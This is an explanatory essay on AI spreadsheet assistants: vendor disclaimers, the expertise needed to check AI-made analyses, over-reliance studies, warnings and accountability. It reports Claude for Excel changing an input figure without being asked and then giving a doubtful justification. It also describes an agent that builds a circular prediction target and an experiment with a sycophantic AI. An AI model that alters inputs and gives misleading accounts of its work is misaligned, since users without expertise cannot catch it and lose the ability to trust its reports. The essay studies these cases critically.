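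Microsoft's best-known disclaimer, "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", comes from the conditions for its consumer Copilot, effective from 24 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The conditions also advise users not to rely on Copilot for anything important. They exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot apps and services unless the app indicates that they apply, so the disclaimer does not automatically apply to Copilot in Excel. However, they also cover conversations with Copilot "through other Microsoft apps and websites", so a home subscriber may find it hard to tell whether the disclaimer applies to them.

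When the sentence attracted attention in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from when Copilot began as a search companion in Bing, and promised to change it in the next update. The explanation is credible because Microsoft had already described the chatbot as for entertainment purposes in its *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, and had told people there not to use it for advice of any kind.

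It isn't clear whether Microsoft has kept that promise. Microsoft (2026) revised the general agreement for its consumer services, effective 30 September. Its summary of the changes mentions a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer list of the versions it covers, but not the entertainment clause, which was in the separate Copilot conditions.

Deleting the sentence would make little practical difference, because the October 2025 conditions also give no warranty, make users "solely responsible" for actions that Copilot takes at their request, and require them to indemnify Microsoft. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the version it captured on 30 September 2026 limits a Copilot user's damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free.

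### The case for the vendors

Vendors have a reasonable case for asking users to check results and for limiting their own liability. A vendor doesn't know whether a loan table is for a classroom exercise or a mortgage application, or whether the person asking for it is an accountant. The user and the employer know what they will do with the result and how much depends on it. A low subscription fee also can't cover insurance against every loss a spreadsheet might cause, and Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service without the limits on its liability.

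The warnings are also honest. Anthropic tells consumers that outputs may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". Microsoft makes a similar point about Copilot's fluent, grammatical explanations. Non-experts are likely to miss the kind of error both companies describe, so warning users is better than saying nothing, even if many ignore the warnings.

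A vendor can't know how much money depends on a forecast, but the request often shows what kind of work it is, which weakens the argument that vendors don't know the user's purpose. An assistant asked to "build a three-statement model" could respond with a list of what to check in one. Vendors themselves suggest asking for capital budgets and buyout models, so they should expect people to use the results for financial decisions.

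Vendors do accept some of the copyright risk of AI output for businesses, perhaps because a customer has no practical way to find out whether an output resembles something in the training data. A non-expert user is in much the same position with a formula they can't read. The comparison isn't perfect, since the vendor chose the training data, while a wrong formula may result from a vague request or a messy workbook. Calculation errors are probably also far more common than copyright claims, so covering them would cost more.

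The larger problem is that the vendors offer these products to people who may not be able to check the results. "Review this carefully" is sensible advice for an accountant, but Microsoft also gives it to people it has told they needn't be Excel experts. None of the four help pages tells users who can't judge a formula to ask somebody who can.

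## How much expertise does it take to check an AI-made analysis?

Judging a formula is only one part of checking an analysis. A checker may need technical knowledge to judge whether the formula or method is sound, subject knowledge to see whether the result makes sense, and local knowledge to know which tab is current and which figures colleagues trust.

### Technical, subject and local knowledge

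Suppose a nurse who manages a hospital ward asks an assistant to forecast January's overtime bill, and the forecast contains three errors:

- The formula that looks up pay rates doesn't require an exact match, so it gives some nurses a colleague's rate. Someone with technical knowledge could catch this by reading the formula.
- The forecast uses the average overtime from June to August. Someone with subject knowledge would object that wards are busier in January, when more people have flu.
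- The pay rates come from a tab called Rates, but the payroll office keeps this year's rates in a tab called Rates 2. Someone with local knowledge would know which tab to use.

The nurse would probably catch the summer average and the old pay rates, but miss the faulty lookup. An Excel specialist from outside the hospital might catch only the lookup. A non-expert user can therefore find some errors that a technical expert would miss.

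Real AI mistakes vary in what a checker needs to know to catch them. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes a study in which 22 people at a software company checked analyses by an early version of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. In one analysis, the tool had calculated a percentage the wrong way round, which is a technical error. In another, it had listed the top-rated Nivea products but ignored those the data called "Nivea Men", an omission a shopper might notice. It had also misread a column headed "2021" in a table of hotel rankings. To catch that, a checker has to know what the table's creator meant by the heading. The researchers gave participants a description of every column, but a user who inherits a workbook may not have one.

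Sometimes only local knowledge helps. Thorne and Collins include the 2026 Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race that was about 37 metres shorter than its advertised 2,400, in their collection of incidents. The spreadsheet of starting positions lacked something that people at the course knew about where the race began, so an Excel expert could have inspected every cell without finding the problem.

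Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, describe checking with two terms from software engineering, verification and validation. Verification means making sure that the spreadsheet correctly carries out the intended model, and it takes mostly technical knowledge. Validation means making sure that the model is right for the business situation, and it takes subject and local knowledge. They point out that validation is harder when the checker has only the spreadsheet, because the checker must first work out from the formulas what the model was supposed to be.

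Grossman and Hsu gave Claude for Excel five business problems in spring 2026. The hardest was a teaching case about a power company, with about 100 figures. Grossman had needed half a day to build a good model for it, while Claude took minutes. All five of Claude's models were correct, except that it had changed one input figure in the power company case. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the answer, too little to matter to a business.

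When Grossman and Hsu asked Claude about the changed figure, it replied that the new one made its calculations more numerically stable. Grossman, an expert in this kind of calculation, didn't believe it. But a person without that expertise, they write, "might nod their head and think they learned something." They also had trusted solutions to all five problems, which an ordinary user lacks, and tested Claude's models by comparing results. Grossman knew enough to doubt the excuse, but they probably found the error through the comparison.

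### What ten marketing professionals missed

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well business users find flaws in AI-made analyses when they are trying to. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly. All had degrees, and none had professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of the same data, which covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at a hypothetical TV company, and listed anything that seemed wrong or missing.

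An AI model had written code for each analysis and explained the method and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation, which Virk and Liu had corrected where it didn't match the code. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it. They earned a base of $8, and the three who did best earned another $6.

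Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws. Many flaws were found by only one participant, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

Statistics were only part of the problem. About 72% of the 79 flaws that the marketing professionals identified involved technical content, so they could criticise a method they had never used. But they also missed flaws that took no training in data science to spot. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object. In another task, the AI looked for ways to increase sales but considered only levels of spending and promotion within the company's past range, and nobody suggested spending more than before.

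Virk and Liu think participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. If so, subject knowledge is less useful for checking than it first seems. A marketing manager who would never forget Christmas in their own sales plan may not notice that a paragraph about correlations leaves it out. Participants were also better at finding faulty reasoning than missing steps, another sign that omissions are especially hard to notice.

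The way an analysis is presented might greatly affect whether people notice a flaw. In one task, the question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 new people and new AI analyses. They laid out each method in numbered steps, and on half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps found the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives.

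Virk and Liu suspect that the alternatives, which were often technical, overwhelmed people who were looking at a simple mistake. But on four of the other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Neither layout was clearly better overall.

These samples are very small. If the two layouts in the second survey worked equally well, a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The model that wrote the analyses, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, is from 2024, and a current assistant would be less likely to test only one price from a range. The survey is evidence about whether people find such flaws, but it doesn't measure how often current assistants make them.

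The study's warnings, bonus and explicit request for flaws probably made participants more careful than most people are at work. But checking was also harder than it would be at work, because participants couldn't open the data and try another price, and they knew less about the imaginary company than they would about their own employer.

The study's biggest gap is that no data scientists took the same test. Virk and Liu show that non-experts missed a lot, but experts might have missed much of it too.

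### Do experts find more?

Researchers have compared experts and novices at finding spreadsheet errors since the early 1990s, and neither group finds every error. Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. In most such studies, researchers plant the errors, which might make them unrealistically hard or easy to find. But *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes an experiment with errors that people had made naturally, and participants found a similar share, 54 of 97 (56%).

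People are much better at writing formulas than at checking them. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people are 95% to 98% accurate when they create formulas, but that individual inspectors find only 50% to 60% of planted errors, even when they look at every formula. An assistant that writes formulas and leaves the checking to users therefore gives them the task they do badly, whether they are accountants or nurses.

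Experience helped little in a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that certified accountants found slightly more errors than business students, and that experienced spreadsheet users finished faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

A later experiment found a larger difference. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to find and correct 42 errors planted in a workbook.

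| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breaches of company rules | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Spelling and other clerical errors | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All errors | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals were also faster, averaging 28 minutes against 36. The workbook required little specialist knowledge, and the instructions supplied the local rules, such as which employees could receive overtime pay, so the professionals' advantage was probably technical. Bishop and McDaid suggest Galletta's result may have differed because participants in that study rated their own expertise.

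The professionals didn't do better than the students on every error. One formula displayed a warning if spending exceeded 7,000, but the instructions gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't read it closely. Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% corrected this mistake and 46% noticed it but made a correction that was also wrong.

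Thoroughness seems to have mattered at least as much as expertise. The number of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Bishop and McDaid also calculated that if students had combined their findings in groups of three, the groups would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, more than the average professional working alone.

All of these people were checking spreadsheets made by humans. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared experts and novices working with a recent AI agent. They gave 20 professionals at a technology company half an hour to build a model to predict which employees were likely to leave. They classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills and experience.

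The instructions pointed out that the data had no column showing who had left. In trials before the study, the agent invented that column from other columns and then used those same columns to predict it, which is circular. If an agent marks everyone who works long hours as having left, it can then "predict" departures from working hours almost perfectly. The resulting accuracy of about 90% doesn't show that the agent can predict who actually left.

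Fifteen participants ended up with a working model. The circular error was in seven of the nine novices' models and four of the six experts' models, and none of those 11 people noticed it. Only two participants recognised the problem, and both were data scientists. Ma and colleagues suggest that expertise is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding what the agent has made. On a test of that understanding, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

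Participants who checked carefully also got less done. Four participants, all experts, gave the agent detailed criticism when they reviewed its work, and after half an hour their notebooks were on average only 16% complete. The average was 79% for the nine who reviewed the work superficially. An employer who judged the participants by these notebooks would probably have preferred the people who checked less.

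Experts and novices alike missed some errors. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues asked all 20 participants to review a flawed analysis. About 70% noticed that it wrongly excluded a group of people, an exclusion the text stated openly. None noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation when the figure beside it was −0.005, or practically zero. Finding that error required comparing a sentence with a number. With only 20 people from one company, the study can't precisely measure the gap between experts and novices, but it shows that experts can miss a basic error in polished AI work.

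The largest comparison is a 2024 experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran with researchers from OpenAI and Boston University. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, covers 487 BCG consultants who did data-science tasks outside their normal skills. Some could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the others worked without AI. To set a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The researchers designed the tasks so that a consultant who simply copied ChatGPT's answers would get them wrong.

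In one of the three tasks, participants had to find the faults in an AI's plan for a statistical analysis, as well as interpret charts and calculate probabilities. Consultants without AI scored 32 percentage points below the data scientists. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 12 points below, and those among them who could already code well scored 5 points below.

ChatGPT therefore made up for more than half of the missing expertise, even on a task that involved finding an AI's mistakes. Newer models can supply more of the technical knowledge. In 2025, Thorne gave 20 models a small spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best model found all 12, but several overlooked profit formulas that left out fixed costs. The nurse could not have learned from any of these models which tab the payroll office uses, unless the workbook contained that information.

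ChatGPT helped the BCG consultants most when they had to write Python code to clean data. With ChatGPT, they scored 14 points below the data scientists, compared with 63 points below without it. Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) explain in *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, BCG's own account of the experiment, that most consultants had cleaned data in other software, so they knew what a correct result looked like even if they couldn't necessarily write the code. On an open-ended forecasting task with no single right answer, even consultants who could code well scored 20 points below the data scientists.

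This is encouraging for users who can't write the formula they ask an assistant for but would recognise its result, and less so for users who ask for a kind of analysis they've never seen.

Using ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made the consultants experts. When they later answered technical questions without AI, those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. They had also become worse at judging which problems ChatGPT could solve. Each task lasted only 90 minutes, so people might learn more over months of use. But Grossman and Hsu worry that their business students won't develop expertise either, because people learn to evaluate models by struggling to build their own, and Claude can now build them instead.

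Experts outside data science also make mistakes when checking AI-made work. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a test in which PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written reports, among which researchers had hidden claims with known answers. It concludes that the specialists were unreliable. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. They gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched their own initial error. An expert's second opinion is less useful if the expert and the AI tend to make the same mistake.

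Experts may still be better at deciding which entries to check. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants using AI software intervened when its stated confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted entries it had flagged as uncertain.

The experiments suggest that expertise helps but isn't enough. The professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study still left more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected. For an employer, asking one accountant to check an AI-made workbook is better than asking the nurse alone, but the accountant will probably miss some errors and may not know about the tab called Rates 2.

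### When better AI makes up for worse checking

How much a user's limited expertise matters also depends on how many errors there are to find. If a workbook has *N* formulas, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the checker finds and fixes a share *d* of the errors, the expected number left is:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

The following figures for a workbook with 200 formulas are hypothetical, although 60% is Panko's average detection rate and 2% is within the range for human-made spreadsheets.

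| | Cell error rate | Errors before checking | Detection rate | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker assistant, better checking | 2% | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Better assistant, worse checking | 0.5% | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Better assistant, no checking | 0.5% | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |

With the better assistant, half as many errors remain after checking, although the checker is only a third as good at finding them. Even unchecked, its work contains fewer errors than the weaker assistant's work does after a competent review. A user who finds only 20% of errors could therefore end up with a more accurate workbook than an expert using an older assistant.

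This is a strong argument against treating poor checking as a disaster in itself. Detection rates could also plausibly fall as assistants improve, because the obvious errors may disappear first. Expertise would still help, since a checker who found 60% of the better assistant's errors would leave 0.4 per workbook instead of 0.8. But that difference is less than half an error, and an employer might reasonably decide that it doesn't justify having an accountant spend an afternoon on a routine budget.

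The calculation counts every error equally, though some cost far more than others. If the weaker assistant leaves 1.6 errors that cost £100 each, the expected loss is £160. If the better one leaves 0.8 errors that cost £10,000 each, it is £8,000. This could happen if assistants stopped making small slips but still chose wrong assumptions. The cost also depends on how people use the spreadsheet. Thorne and Collins found that the worst incidents usually stood out for the importance of the spreadsheet rather than the size of the error. In 2024, one wrongly entered date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million.

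The averages also don't show whether errors tend to occur together. If each formula goes wrong independently, and the checker is equally likely to miss any error, about 80% of workbooks from the weaker assistant would still contain at least one error after checking, compared with about 55% from the better assistant.

Now suppose the better assistant's errors come in batches of 40, because it sometimes misreads a column and then uses it in 40 formulas. If the average is still one wrong formula per workbook, this happens in one workbook out of 40. If the user misses 80% of these batches, one workbook in 50 will have 40 wrong formulas after checking. The average is 0.8 errors per workbook, as before, but 49 workbooks out of 50 are correct and the other one may be useless. Most users would have good reason to think the assistant is reliable, and they would get very little practice finding its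 mistakes.

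## Do non-experts trust fluent AI output too much?

Even people who could find an error will miss it if they don't look. In experiments, people accept many wrong answers from AI, and in some experiments they accept more when the answers come with well-written explanations. They also reject some correct answers, and a non-expert who simply believes a good assistant may get better results than one who keeps doubting it. Whether people trust AI too much depends on the combined effect of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones.

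### Over-reliance and its opposite

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Researchers measure both by showing people prepared AI answers, some right and some wrong, and counting how many of each kind they accept.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each ask an assistant the same 100 yes-or-no questions about a workbook, and the assistant gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

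| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right in the end (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Ben, who doubts a few answers | 76 | 12 | 5% | 60% | 84 |
| Chloe, who doubts a lot of them | 56 | 4 | 30% | 20% | 72 |

Chloe accepts the fewest wrong answers but gets the worst results, because she also rejects 24 correct ones. Ana doesn't check anything and gets better results than Chloe. Only Ben improves on the assistant's results, though he accepts most of its errors.

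Rejecting the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but a non-expert who rejects a wrong formula may not be able to write a correct one.

### Formulas that nobody tested

The most direct evidence about spreadsheets comes from *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 spreadsheet users working with two AI assistants in Excel. One assistant was ordinary, and the other, also called TableTalk, was an experimental one that plans the workbook with the user step by step. Participants had 15 minutes with each assistant. One task was to calculate students' overall grades, with different weights for assignments, participation and exams, and the other was to calculate hours worked and payments due, including overtime.

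Participants did very little testing or debugging with either assistant. Six other spreadsheet users then compared the sheets and found formula errors in the output of both. One evaluator called some sheets made with the ordinary assistant "completely wrong", for example because they ignored the weights. Liang and colleagues conclude that participants over-relied on the AI's formulas.

One participant wanted a formula to display "Excellent" only for a grade of 100%. The participant kept describing the result they wanted instead of reading the formula. TableTalk then wrote a formula that displayed "Excellent" if a row of scores added up to exactly 100, and otherwise displayed the total. The values on the sheet looked the same as before, so the participant didn't notice the formula had changed.

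The evaluators' comments also suggest that a sheet's appearance is a poor indicator of whether its formulas are correct. Of their comments on how polished or complete the TableTalk sheets were, 86% were positive, compared with only half of their comments on correctness.

The study doesn't give an error rate, and its conditions discouraged checking. Liang and colleagues deliberately set tasks too long for the time limit, and nobody finished. Somebody with a half-built sheet might sensibly leave the testing until later. They also told participants to try the AI before doing anything by hand. No group worked without AI, and people seldom tested their spreadsheets before assistants existed, so the participants who left AI-written formulas untested might have left their own untested too.

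An older experiment did include people working without AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at BCG. About half did a task that the researchers designed so that GPT-4, then the best model available, would probably get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's three brands to invest in, using interview notes and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and the interview notes showed why.

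About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got a short training session on using it. This was ordinary consulting work, so AI made people worse at something they knew how to do. Graders also rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the conclusion was wrong, so a manager would have had less reason to question them.

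A current model would probably choose the right brand, so the percentages are out of date. But the consultants had no way of knowing beforehand that the AI would fail at this task, and users today may still be unable to predict such failures.

### Does a good explanation hide a bad answer?

An assistant usually explains its work in clear, confident prose, whether or not the work is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance using real AI products, so they could control whether each one was right and whether it included an explanation or links to sources.

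People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, even when the answer was wrong. They also felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only 3 of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In the other nine cases, a careful reader would have needed to know something about the subject or look it up to spot the error.

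A link from the chat pane to a cell is the closest thing a spreadsheet assistant has to a cited source, but the assistant can't link to a row it overlooked.

The length of an explanation also seems to matter. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people AI answers with different styles of explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, which makes this close to a direct test of fluency.

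*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small experiment. Participants answered on their own, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. Their final answers were right 48.8% of the time.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did not find this effect. Among its roughly 200 participants, explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they thought they relied on the AI. The results may differ partly because Kim and colleagues measured whether people used wrong answers, which someone can do while believing that they don't rely on AI much.

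The results of that experiment are not very reassuring anyway. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants' average confidence in their decisions was about 5.8 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help anyone notice a mistake. Participants' confidence varied slightly more with the AI's certainty, averaging about 5.9 when that certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This would help users if the AI were less certain when it was wrong, but otherwise it would mislead them.

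### Are non-experts easier to persuade?

Non-experts probably do trust fluent AI output too much, but there is less evidence for this than one would expect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which non-experts were more likely to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether an answer was correct.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares people with and without experience of AI, which is different from knowledge of the subject. When the AI was wrong, written explanations misled people without AI experience in 73.3% of cases and people with it in 36.9%. But bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did, in 59.0% of cases. When the AI was right and experienced users had first answered wrongly, they switched to the correct answer after a written explanation only 51.1% of the time.

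Non-experts may also defer to AI because they lack confidence in their own answers. In the small three-stage experiment, each extra point of confidence in a person's original answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. Someone who has never built a cash forecast will probably have little confidence in their own view of it, so they may be more likely to accept the assistant's.

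### What people say they do at work

Experiments show people wrong answers for an hour or so. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, instead surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at least once a week in their ordinary jobs. They gave 936 examples of tasks and said whether they had thought critically while using AI for each one, for example by setting a clear goal, improving the prompt or checking the result. They said they had in 555 cases, or 59%.

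People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more likely when they were more confident in their own ability. A non-expert who thinks "I could never do this, but Copilot can" would be less likely to report thinking critically on both counts.

These are correlations between things people said about themselves. Confidence in AI may cause people to think less, but people may also be confident in AI mainly on easy tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses AI output unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided it was fine. The survey also did not measure whether the output was correct, so it can't show how much of the uncritical use was over-reliance.

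Simpler surveys of checking have produced very different headlines. In August, Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reported that nearly all workers rely on human judgement before turning to technology. In October, Cawley's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (2026) ran under a headline saying that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them.

Estimates of how many workers use AI output without checking it depend on the survey question. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees said they had used AI output at work without evaluating it, which would include anyone who had done so only once. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) has a more useful figure, because the question was about habits. In that survey of 1,012 employed American adults,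 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. The survey was run by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder.

The August headline about human judgement also came from Resume Now. Both results can be true, since a person may think about a problem before asking an AI and then not check its answer.

Other surveys find that many workers distrust AI. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a Connext Global survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI in their daily work. Only 17% said that AI could run with minimal human involvement, while 35% thought it needed light review and another 35% thought it needed dedicated oversight. These answers show how much oversight people think AI needs, but someone who thinks AI output needs review may still skip it when busy.

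Engineers report more concrete ways of checking AI output. According to Allwork.Space (2026), 52% of those surveyed in the US did quick manual calculations, and 29% compared the output with textbooks or industry manuals. Only 9% thought that AI improved accuracy. But an engineer can roughly check the load on a beam because they know how to calculate it, and the nurse with the overtime forecast can't check a lookup formula that way.

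None of these surveys can measure how many errors people let through. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but they could only report mistakes they knew about.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes time, and it is harder to plan than other work. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls this the "verification burden". According to Feigh, people usually know when something they are making is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). This makes it hard to know when to stop.

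The burden of checking AI output may be large. Onrec reports a survey by the AI company UnlikelyAI in which UK respondents estimated how much time their organisation's employees spend on AI. The estimates averaged 2 hours 41 minutes a week using it and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. If these estimates are roughly right, many employees do a lot of checking. But they are guesses, partly about other people's work, and the second figure includes time spent redoing work as well as checking it.

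For a non-expert, the effort may not be worth it. The expected saving from a check is:

*p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious error, *d* is the chance that the checker finds it, and *L* is the loss if nobody does. Suppose a forecast has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost £500. A checker who finds 60% of errors saves £6 on average, while one who finds 20% saves £2. If the check takes ten minutes and the checker earns £20 an hour, it costs £3.33, so only the better checker's work is worth the cost. If the error would cost £5,000, the check is worthwhile for both.

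On small jobs, non-experts are the least able to find errors and also have the least reason to look for them. They don't skip checking out of laziness or blind faith in AI, and telling them to be more careful wouldn't make checking more worthwhile.

Deadlines make checking even harder. Some of the people Lee and colleagues surveyed said they didn't think critically because they lacked time, and others did not see it as part of their job. AI can also add to the pressure, and people who use it to keep up have little time to check its output. Samantha Gloede of the accounting firm KPMG, discussing a survey of AI use at work, told Euronews (2025) that employees feel they will fall behind competitors if they don't use AI.

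Long runs of good results may be the most important reason non-experts trust AI output too much. If an assistant gets 1% of formulas wrong, and its errors are independent, there is a 61% chance that a user's first 50 formulas will all be right. The user would naturally relax after that, but 50 correct formulas prove less than they seem to. Even an assistant that got 6% wrong would have about a 5% chance of producing them.

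An assistant is also likely to look more accurate to non-experts than it is, because they miss some of its errors. If it gets 5% of formulas wrong and a user notices one error in five, the user catches only one bad formula in every 100 and misses four.

Experiments like the one by Kim and colleagues are short and show participants wrong answers often, so they can't measure how much less careful people become over time. These experiments may underestimate over-reliance among people who have used an assistant for months without noticing a problem.

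### When it makes sense to trust the assistant

A person who checks an AI's work doesn't always improve it. *AI Knows Best?* notes that people working with AI often do no better than the AI alone, even when they do better than people without it. Sometimes, like Chloe in the table, they lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching errors.

If a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and the assistant 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the assistant is right in 86% of their disagreements. The user should therefore normally defer to it. An expert who is also right 90% of the time has no such reason to defer, because each is equally likely to be right when they disagree.

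Non-experts have more reason to trust their own judgment about local facts. Suppose the nurse would be right 95% of the time about whether payroll uses the tab called Rates 2, and the assistant 60%. When they disagreed, the assistant would be right only 7% of the time. A sensible nurse would therefore defer to the assistant about how to write a lookup but overrule it about where the pay rates are.

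Fluency makes it harder to trust an assistant selectively, because it may write just as confidently about the tab as about the formula. Some people are still selective. In BCG's 2024 experiment, ChatGPT helped consultants even on tasks where copying its answers would have failed. The claim that non-experts trust AI too much in general is therefore too simple, since they may trust it about the right amount on average and still believe it on the questions where they know better.

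### Do warnings make people more careful?

Vendors rely heavily on telling users to check the output, but a warning works only if people notice it, understand it and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that AI disclaimers tend to fail because they appear beside every answer, regardless of the risk, so people stop noticing them. They could even increase trust if people take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest about its limits.

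*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on warnings in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI, one that tended to flatter them and agree with them. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout: a basic notice about AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about sycophancy and its effects.

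The basic notice didn't measurably change what people thought of the AI. The two stronger warnings made people more critical of it, and the one that described the effects of sycophancy slightly lowered their opinion of its answers. But the warnings had only a limited effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them.

Findings about personal dilemmas may not apply to budgets, because people may be more willing to doubt a number than a sympathetic listener. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed many flaws in sales analyses despite the warnings, but might have missed even more without them.

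More specific information seems to help more. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Extra steps, such as making users wait before seeing the AI's answer, can also help. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, such steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

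A general warning applies equally to the 95 correct formulas and the five wrong ones, so it can't help anyone choose which to inspect. If an assistant told the nurse that it had taken the pay rates from the Rates tab and that the workbook also had a Rates 2 tab, the nurse would know what to check.

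## Who answers for the error when junior staff rely on AI-made analysis?

In many offices, a junior employee uses an AI assistant to produce an analysis, a manager reviews it, and a director or partner approves it. The director or partner is formally responsible for the result. But each person usually sees less of the work than the one before, and may assume that somebody else has checked the rest.

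### One forecast and three people

Suppose a building-supplies firm has won three large customers, who will together buy £150,000 of materials a month from January. The bank asks whether the firm will need an overdraft. Maya, who has just joined the finance team, asks a spreadsheet assistant for a 12-month cash-flow model based on the firm's workbook. The assistant builds a model in which every customer pays one month after buying, as the firm's existing customers do. The new customers have three months to pay, but their terms are on a tab the assistant didn't read.

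The model's lowest balance is £180,000, at the end of March. That includes £300,000 from the new customers for January and February, none of which will have arrived by then, so the firm will be £120,000 overdrawn.

Maya can open every cell. She checks that the totals add up and that the opening balance matches the bank statement, and both checks pass. She has never built a cash forecast, so she doesn't think to ask where the payment terms came from. She assumes that Tom, her manager, would notice anything serious.

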